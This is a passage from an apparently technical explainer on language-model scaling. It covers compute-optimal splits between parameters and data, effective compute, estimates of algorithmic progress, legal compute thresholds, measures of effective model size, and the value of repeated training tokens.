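Chinchilla did worse than Gopher on four MMLU subjects, including formal logic and college mathematics. DeepMind also changed the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the parameters), the tokenizer and the mix of text, so the split between parameters and data may not explain all of the improvement over Gopher. Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula suggests that the split explains much of it. The table below applies the formula to both models and to a hypothetical third with the same compute as Chinchilla but a tenth of the parameters.

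| Model | N | D | Penalty for too few parameters | Penalty for too little text | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Imaginary small model | 7 billion | 14 trillion | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.27 |

The imaginary ability in the previous section required a reducible loss below 0.30. Gopher's is 0.303 before rounding, so it would narrowly lack the ability, while the other two models would have it. A plot against compute would show the ability as both absent and present at nearly the same amount of compute.

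### How to split a budget

A developer with a fixed budget can buy a larger model only by training it on less text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, making the model 1 percent larger removes about α percent of the parameter penalty and adds about β percent to the data penalty. The best split is where these two changes cancel:

α · A / N^α = β · B / D^β

Combining this with C = 6ND gives

N ∝ C^(β/(α+β)) and D ∝ C^(α/(α+β))

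With the fitted values, the exponents are 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens. Gopher is far from this balance, since the data side of the equation is about four times the parameter side. Chinchilla is closer, though the best size for its compute budget under this formula is only 40 billion parameters.

Hoffmann and colleagues checked the result in two other ways. They chose nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP and trained models of many sizes on each. At every budget, the loss fell and then rose as the models got larger, and the size with the lowest loss was the best. This gave exponents of 0.49 and 0.51. They also took the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50 for both.

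Two years earlier, Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. Their exponents were 0.73 for parameters and 0.27 for tokens. Given ten times the compute, they recommended making the model 5.5 times as large and using 1.8 times as much text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues recommended multiplying each by about three. Many developers followed the earlier advice, which is why they trained GPT-3, Gopher and several other models of the period on roughly 300 billion tokens.

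Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the learning rate, which sets how large each adjustment to the parameters is. Developers usually lower it over the course of a run, and the loss is lowest once the learning rate has come down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for all their models and treated the loss partway through a run as the result of a shorter run. That loss was too high because the learning rate had not yet fallen, so training on less text looked worse than it was. Kaplan and colleagues also relied on small models, many with under 100 million parameters, and the trend bends slightly at larger sizes. Later work identified the omission of embedding parameters and a fixed-length warm-up period at the start of every run as two further causes, according to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025).

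This led to a practical rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses that the rule only minimizes loss for a fixed training budget. Serving millions of users also costs money, and small models are cheaper to run, so many developers now train far past 20 tokens per parameter. The imaginary small model above, with 2,000 tokens per parameter, is an extreme case. By the formula, its loss is slightly higher than Chinchilla's, but each token it writes costs about a tenth as much.

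### Effective compute

Effective compute is meant to improve on training compute as a measure of scale. It is the compute a fixed reference recipe would need to match a model's performance. The recipe covers everything about training except scale, such as the network design, the optimiser, the choice of text and the split between N and D.

Gopher can serve as an example, with Hoffmann and colleagues' best split as the reference recipe. The first step is to fit the curve for that recipe. From their formula, the lowest reducible loss for a budget C is about

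0.240 × (5.9 × 10²³ / C)^0.154

The second step is to find the value of C at which this curve reaches Gopher's reducible loss of 0.303. This is about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the compute DeepMind used to train Gopher. The same calculation gives 2.8 × 10²³ for the imaginary small model and 4.9 × 10²³ for Chinchilla. The three models used nearly the same training compute, but their effective compute differs by a factor of almost four.

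Researchers more often use the method to compare an old recipe with a new one. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. According to the 2025 curve, the old recipe would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the new model. The new model's effective compute is therefore 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 terms, and the efficiency gain is 10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵), or about 3.3.

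Effective compute depends heavily on the slope of the reference curve. If a new training recipe lowers the reducible loss by 10 percent, that is equivalent to doubling the compute on a curve with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.154. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own runs, which would make the same improvement equivalent to 3.1 times the compute.

The method also fails where the reference curve is flat. If models trained using the old recipe with 10²⁰ to 10²³ FLOP all score at chance on a test, a new model that also scores at chance could match any point in that range. Effective compute must therefore be calculated from a measure that improves steadily, such as loss or a combined score from many tests. If researchers calculated it from the test they were studying, a plot of that test against effective compute would reproduce the reference curve and could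 not show whether the ability had emerged unexpectedly.

### How fast recipes improve

In an early estimate, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) combined a 25-fold gain in efficiency at recognising images with the growth in raw compute, and concluded that the largest experiments had 7.5 million times as much effective compute in 2018 as in 2012. Such estimates depend on which level of performance researchers choose to match. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that they could vary about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one, because an old model may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a modern score.

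*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) used results from hundreds of systems released between 2012 and 2023 to estimate that pretraining became about three times more efficient each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared compute with a general ability score instead of loss. Epoch AI, the research group that published it, reports that developers need about six times less compute each year to reach the same ability.

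The highest figure is from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), an essay from MIRI, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI. It estimates how quickly later models match an earlier one with less compute, and includes gains from training after pretraining. A commenter on LessWrong objected that a few wasteful models, such as Grok 3, drive the result. It is easy to match a model whose developer made up for a poor recipe with extra compute, and doing so is weak evidence of progress among the best recipes. At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* counts only improvements to the core learning method and excludes the initial adoption of a well-tuned transformer.

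| Source | What it compares | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | Core learning method only, since 2018 | 1.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Reconstructed pretraining gains, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | about 3 times |
| Epoch AI | Ability score of leading models | about 6 times |
| MIRI | Catching up with earlier models, 2023–2025 | 16 to 60 times |

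Much of the difference between the estimates comes from what each one includes. The sixfold figure seems the most relevant to emergence because it concerns ability and not just loss, but it is an average over many abilities. The section on training data covers a separate dispute about how much of the gain came from better data rather than better model design.

### Whether the gain depends on scale

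Each of these figures is a single multiplier, which is valid only if a better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in small and large runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by removing the past decade's improvements one at a time from a small transformer and measuring how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a 21.7-fold improvement over the LSTM, an older type of network, but the measured total was 7.9-fold. The 2024 study had estimated 22,000-fold progress over the period.

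They then trained LSTMs and transformers at a range of sizes. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and carries forward a summary, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier token directly. The transformer's advantage grew with scale. To reach a fairly easy loss target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer, and to reach a harder one it needed 29 times as much.

This happens whenever two recipes have different exponents. If the reducible loss falls as C^(−a) for the old recipe and as C^(−b) for the new one, the gain at compute C is proportional to

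C^(b/a − 1)

The gain is constant when a and b are equal and grows without limit when b is larger. Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and estimated a 352-fold gain from switching to transformers, and another 3.7-fold gain from adopting Hoffmann and colleagues' split. Including the smaller changes, they estimated a total gain of about 3,360-fold. The two large changes made up 88 percent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

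The rate of progress can depend on the reference recipe. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models with growing compute budgets. The models' efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, while their advantage over ordinary transformers stays fixed at a factor of two.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* tested for changing exponents and found the effect negligible. But its data came from published models, in which compute and date rise together, so gains from scale are hard to separate from gains over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes in its main estimate that better recipes shift the line relating ability to the logarithm of compute without changing its slope, though an appendix considers what would follow if the slope changed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) says that work from 2025 showed "conclusively"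 that models with a single multiplier are wrong. This is too strong if it rests on experiments like those of Gundlach and colleagues. Their largest transformer had 29 million parameters, the 352-fold figure is a long extrapolation, and they acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap. There is good evidence that some gains depend on scale, but the size of those gains at modern compute budgets is uncertain.

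Davidson thinks the resulting bias is small for a company that compares recipes every few months, because compute grows little between comparisons. In his invented example, running the 2026 recipe at the 2025 budget reduces the gain from 3.3 to 2.5. The bias is much larger for estimates that span a decade.

### What better recipes do to thresholds

If an ability appears at a fixed level of effective compute, its threshold in FLOP falls each year by the same factor that efficiency rises. GPT-3's arithmetic scores rose sharply at about 2 × 10²² FLOP in 2020. If efficiency tripled every year, the threshold would fall to 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP by 2026. If efficiency grew sixfold every year, the threshold would fall to 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, about enough to train a model with 60 million parameters on 20 tokens per parameter.

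The second figure is hard to believe, partly because the rate of progress may depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP the total progress over about a decade could be only 20-fold. If they are right, compute thresholds have fallen quickly at large budgets and much more slowly at small ones, so a yearly gain measured on leading models should not be applied to an ability that first appeared in 2020.

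Scale dependence also makes jumps harder to predict. Developers usually test a new recipe on small runs before trying it on a large one. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a change could seem modest or even harmful in small runs but help greatly in a large one. A forecaster who extends the old recipe's curve would then underestimate the large model, and an ability could appear earlier than expected even if it depended smoothly on loss.

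A chart of raw compute that mixes models from several years has no single threshold, because the training recipe differs between models. Plotting effective compute can bring the points closer to one curve, but this uses information about how the models performed, which is not available before training.

### Compute thresholds in law

Some laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safeguards. As passed in 2024, the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the state laws on frontier AI cover transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

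The main argument for a compute threshold is practical. A developer can calculate 6ND before training begins, whereas ability tests need a finished model. A threshold also exempts companies that could not afford to train a leading model. Large training runs need large clusters of chips, which inspectors can find, so several proposals for international agreements rely on monitoring compute. The case is stronger if the gains from new algorithms depend on scale, because small, unmonitored developers would then benefit less from them.

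The case against training compute as a measure of scale became stronger in December 2026, when *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed data about training runs at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study, is now Anthropic's chief science officer. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026), a Chinese news report on the disclosure, adds that Kaplan expects a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding that figure. He still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research because experiments and the production of training data use so much of it, though the final model's C includes none of that compute.

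backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning after pretraining, and calls it "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. He guesses that Claude Fable 5 may have needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that newer methods save a factor of about three. On those guesses, a rival would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it.

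Since June 2026, Anthropic has asked for the threshold for large developers to be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOP, 机器之心 reports. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a draft federal bill that uses this threshold. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times more, and that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies. Kaplan's disclosure weakens the first point, at least for most Claude models, but the second doesn't depend on it. As computing gets cheaper, more companies will cross any fixed threshold. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces a post in which Sacks predicts that the bill "will eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

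Lowering the compute threshold would also help only temporarily. A tenfold cut would offset about two years of progress if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, and about 15 months if it falls sixfold a year.

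## Parameter count and effective size

A program can count the numbers in a model's file, but researchers disagree about which ones to include in the parameter count N, and for some current models the choice changes N more than twentyfold. Parameters also differ in how much they affect what a network computes, and several measures of effective size are meant to correct for that.

### Counting with and without embeddings

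A model's width is the length of the list of numbers it keeps for each token. The number of embedding parameters grows in proportion to the width, while the number in the rest of the network grows with its square. Embeddings therefore make up most of the parameters in small models but only a small share in large ones, as the five models trained in *Why Larger Models Learn More* (Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) show. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's published layer sizes, and "embeddings" here includes the table that turns the network's final output back into tokens.

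| Name of model | All parameters | Without embeddings | Share in embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 7.0 million | 0.5 million | 92% |
| 20M | 28.8 million | 9.4 million | 67% |
| 300M | 371 million | 268 million | 28% |
| 1B | 1.28 billion | 1.07 billion | 16% |
| 4B | 4.71 billion | 4.29 billion | 9% |

From the first model to the second, the total parameter count grows 4-fold and the count without embeddings grows 18-fold. An ability that appeared between the two models would look far more sudden when plotted against the total count.

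Leaving embeddings out of the parameter count is one reason Kaplan and colleagues found a higher exponent for model size than Hoffmann and colleagues. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* considers 20 hypothetical models, ranging from 790 parameters to 1.58 billion. Leaving out their embeddings raises the exponent from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78, close to what Kaplan and colleagues reported. Anyone who combines scaling laws from different papers has to convert the parameter counts first, as *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) does for the older image and video laws.

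### Total and active parameters

In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The total parameter count includes every expert, while the active count includes only the parameters used for a single token. Moonshot AI's model card *Kimi K3* describes a Chinese model with downloadable weights that has 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones. The model uses 16 of its 896 experts for each token.

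| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 175 billion |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 32 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion |

K3 has 16 times as many total parameters as GPT-3 but about 40 percent fewer active parameters. Its total count is 27 times its active count, which is about the same as the ratio between the two largest GPT-3 models in Schaeffer and colleagues' plots. On a chart of active parameters, K3 would be to the left of GPT-3, so any skill that K3 has and GPT-3 lacks would seem to disappear as models grow. K3's predecessor, which *Kimi K2* (2025) describes, would be even further left.

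The active count determines the training compute per token, and the total count determines how much memory the model needs. Loss depends on both. Moonshot AI found with K2 that adding experts improved the model even when the active count stayed the same, according to the review *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026). The gains have a practical limit, because as experts are added, each one eventually receives too few tokens per step for the hardware to work efficiently. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (2026) describes eleven small models with about 82 million active parameters each and totals from 82 million to 765 million. A plot against active parameters would put all eleven at the same position on the horizontal axis, yet the mixture-of-experts models overfit more when their training text repeats.

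The active parameter count doesn't rank current models well either. *K2-Horizon* (2026) presents a model with 375 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active. At release, the model ranked first or second among open-weight models on most tests of coding and agentic work (carrying out tasks in many steps), although all but one of its competitors had more active parameters.

Two models can also share both counts and differ in ability. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes a successor to K3 that the company made by training K3 much more after pretraining. The successor scored 61.2 percent on an internal test of long coding tasks, up from K3's 55.95 percent. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report by 问舟 (2026), gives the successor the same 2.8 trillion and 104 billion parameters as K3, though Moonshot AI also replaced some of its attention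 layers.

### Depth

A standard transformer with L layers and width d has about 12Ld² parameters, excluding embeddings. A network with 16 layers of width 1,024 therefore has about 201 million parameters, the same as one with a single layer of width 4,096. The two can't do the same things, because layers run in sequence and each can use the previous layer's output.

Copying from context shows why the number of layers matters. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later reaches "Harry" again. A transformer can predict "Potter" in two steps, using attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. A head in one layer marks each token with the token before it, so "Potter" carries the mark "Harry". A head in a later layer, called an induction head, searches for a token whose mark matches the current token and predicts the token it finds. With only one layer, the marks don't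 exist yet when the search happens. In *One-layer Transformers Fail to Solve the Induction Heads Task* (2024), Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky proved that a one-layer transformer can do this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) measures how much a model benefits from earlier text by subtracting its loss on the 500th token of a passage from its loss on the 50th. This difference was below 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens. By 5 billion tokens it had risen to roughly 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. It was about the same for models of many sizes, but the one-layer model barely developed the ability. The ability therefore looks sudden when plotted against training tokens and nearly flat when plotted against parameter count, but it depends heavily on whether the network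 has a second layer.

Average loss can hide differences in ability between deep and shallow models. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues found that a 6-layer model of width 4,288 came within 3 percent of the loss of a 48-layer model of width 1,600. Depth made little difference to the loss averaged over all tokens, but an ability that needs many sequential steps could still depend heavily on it.

### Precision-adjusted count

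A computer stores each parameter with a limited number of bits. Pretraining has usually used 16, and rounding to fewer bits saves memory and computation but makes each parameter less exact. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, treat rounding as a loss of parameters. If a model's weights have P bits during training, its effective count is

N_eff = N · (1 − e^(−P/γ))

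where γ measures how sensitive the weights are to rounding. To estimate it, they trained 465 models, with 30 to 220 million parameters each, at precisions from 3 to 16 bits. They then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula with N_eff in place of N. For weights, γ came out at 2.67. Ignoring a small offset that they also fitted, this gives:

| Bits per weight | N_eff as a share of N |
|---|---|
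| 3 | 67% |
| 4 | 78% |
| 8 | 95% |
| 16 | over 99% |

Lower precision also reduces the compute needed for each operation, so a developer can train a larger model or use more text with the same total compute. Kumar and colleagues weigh these effects and estimate that 7 to 8 bits is best for any amount of compute when the network's intermediate results are rounded too. Below 4 bits, a model would need more than four times as many parameters to reach the same loss.

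The correction is usually small on plots of emergence. By this formula, 4-bit weights move a model left by about a third of a doubling, whereas switching from total to active parameters moves K3 by almost five doublings. Rounding the weights after training can do more harm. Kumar and colleagues found that this harm grows by about 40 percent with each doubling of the training text. Beyond some point, further training improves the original model but makes the rounded version worse. The rounded version might therefore lose an ability as training compute increases, though they measured only loss, not abilities.

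The measure's main weakness is that its result depends on the rounding method. *QuEST* (2025) fits a similar multiplier for a different rounding method and finds that the best precision is about 4 bits. *Scaling Laws for Floating Point Quantization Training* (2025) reports that Kumar and colleagues' formula fits low-precision runs poorly. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) still uses the general idea, with an effective count that levels off as the number of bits rises.

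### Intrinsic dimension

Many parameters might be unnecessary for a given task even at full precision. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, tested this by restricting how a network could change during training. They set its N parameters to

θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ holds the random starting values, P is a fixed random table with N rows and d columns, and z is a list of d numbers. Training adjusts only z, and each number in z shifts all N parameters together. The researchers repeat the training with larger and larger d. The smallest d at which the network reaches 90 percent of its normal performance is the intrinsic dimension.

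A network with 199,210 parameters had an intrinsic dimension of only about 750 when trained to recognise handwritten digits. When Li and colleagues varied the network's width and depth, the number of parameters changed by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension changed by only 1.33 times. The intrinsic dimension depended more on the task and the type of network. It was about 290 for a convolutional network, which is designed for images, trained on the same digits, and about 6,000 for learning to play the video game Pong.

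*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) applied the method to pretrained language models. Adjusting about 200 numbers was enough for RoBERTa to reach 90 percent of its full performance at recognising paraphrases. Larger pretrained models tended to need fewer dimensions, so a graph with intrinsic dimension on the horizontal axis would often place them to the left of smaller ones. Intrinsic dimension measures how much a network still has to change to learn a task, and leaves out what it learned earlier. The measured value is also only an upper limit, since well-chosen directions might require fewer numbers than random ones.

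### Effective model complexity

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) measured size by how much data a network can fit. The effective model complexity of a training procedure is the largest number of examples it can train on while keeping its average error on those examples at or below a small threshold. To find it, researchers train the network on larger and larger samples until it can no longer fit them. The training procedure includes both the network and how it is trained, so longer training can raise the complexity without adding parameters.

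This explains an odd pattern they found when they trained image classifiers of many widths on photographs, some of them deliberately mislabelled. As width increased, the error on new photographs fell, rose to a peak and fell again. The peak came where the complexity roughly equalled the number of training examples, so that the network could only just fit them all, including the wrong labels. A plot that began at the peak would show steady improvement with size, while one that ended there would suggest that larger networks are worse.

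More data can move a network into the peak. For some sizes of translation model, training on 18,000 examples gave worse results than training on 4,000. The researchers used 0.1 for ε but admit that they have no principled way to choose it and no exact definition of the peak's width. The measure is also awkward for large language models, which read much of their text only once and don't fit it closely.

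### The local learning coefficient

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics developed by Sumio Watanabe, measures effective size by how precisely a network's parameters have to be set. Take a trained network that sits at a minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most ε higher. Let V(ε) be the volume of this region. As ε shrinks towards zero,

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1)

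where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and m, called the multiplicity, is usually a minor correction. Halving ε divides the volume by about 2^λ, so a large λ means that few settings work almost as well.

In a regular model, the loss rises as the square of the distance in all d directions, where d is the number of parameters. The region is then a ball (or a stretched one) with a radius proportional to √ε and a volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Neural networks aren't regular, because many changes to their parameters barely affect the loss. Examples with two parameters show how this affects λ.

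| Rise in loss near the minimum | Volume is proportional to | λ |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | ε | 1 |
| x² + y⁴ | ε^(3/4) | 3/4 |
| x² (y has no effect) | ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |

The first row is the regular case, where λ = d/2 and d = 2. A parameter that has no effect adds nothing to λ, and one that matters only slightly adds less than a half, so 2λ works as an effective parameter count.

Nobody can calculate the volume directly for a real network. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimate λ by taking many small random steps around the trained parameters, with a pull back toward them. They average the loss over these steps, subtract the loss at the trained parameters, and multiply the difference by a constant that depends on the amount of data. If many directions are flat, the loss hardly rises and the estimate is low.

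The theory also suggests why change might be sudden. In Bayesian inference, the region of settings that fits best after n examples is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n · loss + λ · ln n

Suppose a complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a λ that is 10 higher. Bayesian inference favors the simple solution up to about 9,100 examples and the complicated one after that, so the preferred solution switches even though the amount of data grows gradually. Ordinary training is not Bayesian inference, so Hoogland and colleagues use this only as an analogy.

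They tracked λ while training a two-layer language model with about 3 million parameters. They divided training into stages at the points where the λ curve briefly levelled off, then looked for changes in what the model could do.

| Training steps | What the model developed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | Predicting the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | Common phrases of three or four tokens, and use of word position |
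| 6,500 to 8,500 | Heads that mark each token with the one before it |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Induction heads, and better predictions from earlier text |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

New abilities roughly coincided with most of the stages, although the parameter count never changed. Training with other random seeds produced similar stages. The match is looser inside the network. The heads that later formed the copying mechanism had begun to work together in the second stage, before this was visible in their output. A second model, with about 50,000 parameters, learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. Four of its five stages also matched a change.

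But λ doesn't always rise with ability. In the language model, it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, just as the first half of the copying mechanism was forming. In the second model, it fell during two late stages, while predictions improved on typical inputs and got worse on unusually large ones. On a plot with λ as the horizontal axis, training would therefore sometimes move from right to left. Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages from completed curves, so they haven't shown that λ can forecast an ability. They also say that a causal link hasn't been established. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies a version of the measure to individual attention heads, which may help locate what changes within each stage.

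### What a larger network buys

If so many parameters are redundant, it is puzzling that larger networks learn things that smaller ones don't. Huang and colleagues think competition between common and rare tasks in the training data explains much of this.

Huang and colleagues start from the loss formula, in which unlimited text removes the penalty for too little data but not the one for too few parameters. With Hoffmann and colleagues' fitted values, a model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters could not reach Chinchilla's loss with any amount of text. Huang and colleagues concede that power laws may not hold at that extreme, so they built an artificial problem to test what a small network fails to learn.

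The problem was a mixture of 32 tasks, some much more frequent than others. Each task consisted of several features of decreasing strength. A network of width w had room for only w features across all tasks. Huang and colleagues proved that the best network keeps the features with the highest utility, which is the task's frequency multiplied by the feature's strength. The next table applies this rule to a simpler, invented case with one common task (92 percent of the data) and one rare task (8 percent).

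| Feature | Frequency × strength | Utility | Width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common task, first | 0.92 × 1 | 0.92 | 1 |
| Common task, second | 0.92 × 1/4 | 0.23 | 2 |
| Common task, third | 0.92 × 1/9 | 0.10 | 3 |
| Rare task, first | 0.08 × 1 | 0.08 | 4 |
| Common task, fourth | 0.92 × 1/16 | 0.06 | 5 |

The total loss falls in ever smaller steps as the network widens. The error on the rare task stays the same until the width reaches 4, then drops by about 61 percent (if the strengths continue as 1/25, 1/36 and so on). Total loss can therefore fall steadily while performance on one task improves suddenly. In the real experiment with 32 tasks, wider networks learned rarer tasks, as the rule predicts, and training for up to ten times longer did not lower the loss further.

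Huang and colleagues next tested how wide networks learn a task they seldom see. They withheld a rare task for up to 1,280 steps at a time and then supplied a large dose of it, keeping its overall frequency constant. Narrow networks learned some of the task from each dose but lost it as training on the common tasks overwrote the change. Wide networks kept part of what they had learned and added to it at the next dose. Once a network has learned the common tasks well, those tasks produce only weak corrections to its parameters, so they overwrite less.

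Huang and colleagues then trained the five language models in the first table of this section on up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text. They gave 100 random tokens hidden values from 0 to 99 and mixed two artificial tasks into the text. One was to say which of two tokens had the higher value, and the other was to add their values, starting again from 0 after 99. The frequency of task examples ranged from about 1,000 per batch to one every ten batches. The researchers held out half of the 10,000 possible examples of each task for testing, so a model could not succeed by memorizing.

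Only the larger models learned the rarer versions of the tasks. Spacing mattered here too, with 100 examples every 100 batches leading to a higher loss than one example in every batch, although the total was the same. To look for interference, the researchers measured the cosine similarity between the corrections to the most relevant neurons from ordinary text and those from the comparison task. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.10 in the 20M model, with a batch-to-batch spread of 0.09, and less than 0.0001 in the 1B model, with a spread of 0.02. Ordinary text therefore disturbed the task much more in the smaller model.

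This is good evidence that retention matters, but it doesn't exclude other advantages of size, such as learning more from each example. Huang and colleagues regard these explanations as complementary. The evidence also concerns width more than depth, because four of the five models had 16 layers and the smallest had 8. The width at which a model learns a rare task depends on how often the task occurs in the data. Huang and colleagues suggest that including more examples of a task might teach it more efficiently than building a larger model.

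## Training data: amount, repetition, quality and diversity

Developers can change what a model learns by training it on more text, repeating text, or using better or more varied text. D, the number of training tokens, includes both new and repeated text, so a plot against D doesn't separate their effects. It also doesn't show the text's quality or variety.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
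| Amount | D, every token the model processes during training |
| Repetition | R = D / U, the number of passes over U distinct tokens |
| Quality | How much training compute the text saves compared with some other text |
| Diversity | The number of distinct tasks or patterns in the text |

The scaling laws of Hoffmann and colleagues cover only the amount of training data, because they assume that every token is new. Developers increasingly reuse text as they run short of new material.

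### Repeated tokens

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, with 10 million to 9 billion parameters, to find out how much fresh text a repeated text is worth. They replace D in the scaling law with an effective amount of data:

D′ = U + U · R* · (1 − e^(−(R − 1)/R*))

The first pass over the training data counts in full, and each later pass adds less than the one before. The constant R*, fitted at about 15, sets how quickly the value of repeated data decays.

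| Passes | Tokens processed | Equivalent fresh tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4U | 3.7U |
| 16 | 16U | 10.5U |
| 40 | 40U | 14.9U |
| 100 | 100U | 16.0U |

The first few passes are therefore almost as good as new text, but any number of passes is worth at most 16U. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters was trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5 percent higher than that of a model of the same size trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

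Repeating training data can change the threshold at which an ability appears. With 150 billion training tokens, the penalty for too little text was 0.305, too high for a model of any size to have the hypothetical ability from the section on axes. By the formula, sixteen passes over those tokens are equivalent to about 1.6 trillion fresh ones, which lowers the penalty to 0.16, and a large enough model could then have the ability. A plot that counted only distinct tokens would show the ability appearing with no change in the amount of data.

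The formula has a blind spot, which is that D′ never falls below U, so extra passes can't do harm. In practice they can. Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, trained models with 23 to 361 million parameters for up to 16 passes. Where they could make the comparison, about a quarter of the repeated runs ended with a higher loss than a single pass over the same text. They describe the cost of repetition, relative to the same number of fresh tokens, by

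extra loss = 0.0203 · z^1.07, with z = (R − 1) · N / U

The loss is in bits per byte of text, and N includes embeddings. The extra loss from repetition grows with the number of passes and shrinks with more distinct text per parameter. With 20 training tokens per parameter, four passes give z ≈ 0.6 and an extra loss of about 0.01, which fits the earlier finding that four passes barely raise the loss.

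Since N appears in z, larger models start to get worse after fewer passes over the same text. On a billion distinct tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. The two largest models were worse after 32 passes than after one. When Chai and Xiong increased the amount of distinct text in proportion to model size, the best number stayed close to 4 on web pages. If a family of models is trained for many passes on one fixed corpus, the larger models could therefore lack an ability that the smaller ones have, and a plot against N would not show why.

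N, U and R together don't fully determine the loss. With all three held fixed, repeating each chunk of text many times in a row, instead of once per pass, raised the loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte. Repetition was also more harmful for computer code than for books. The exact constants may not carry over to large commercial models, because Chai and Xiong left out weight decay and dropout, two common techniques that discourage memorization. They also measured loss rather than abilities.

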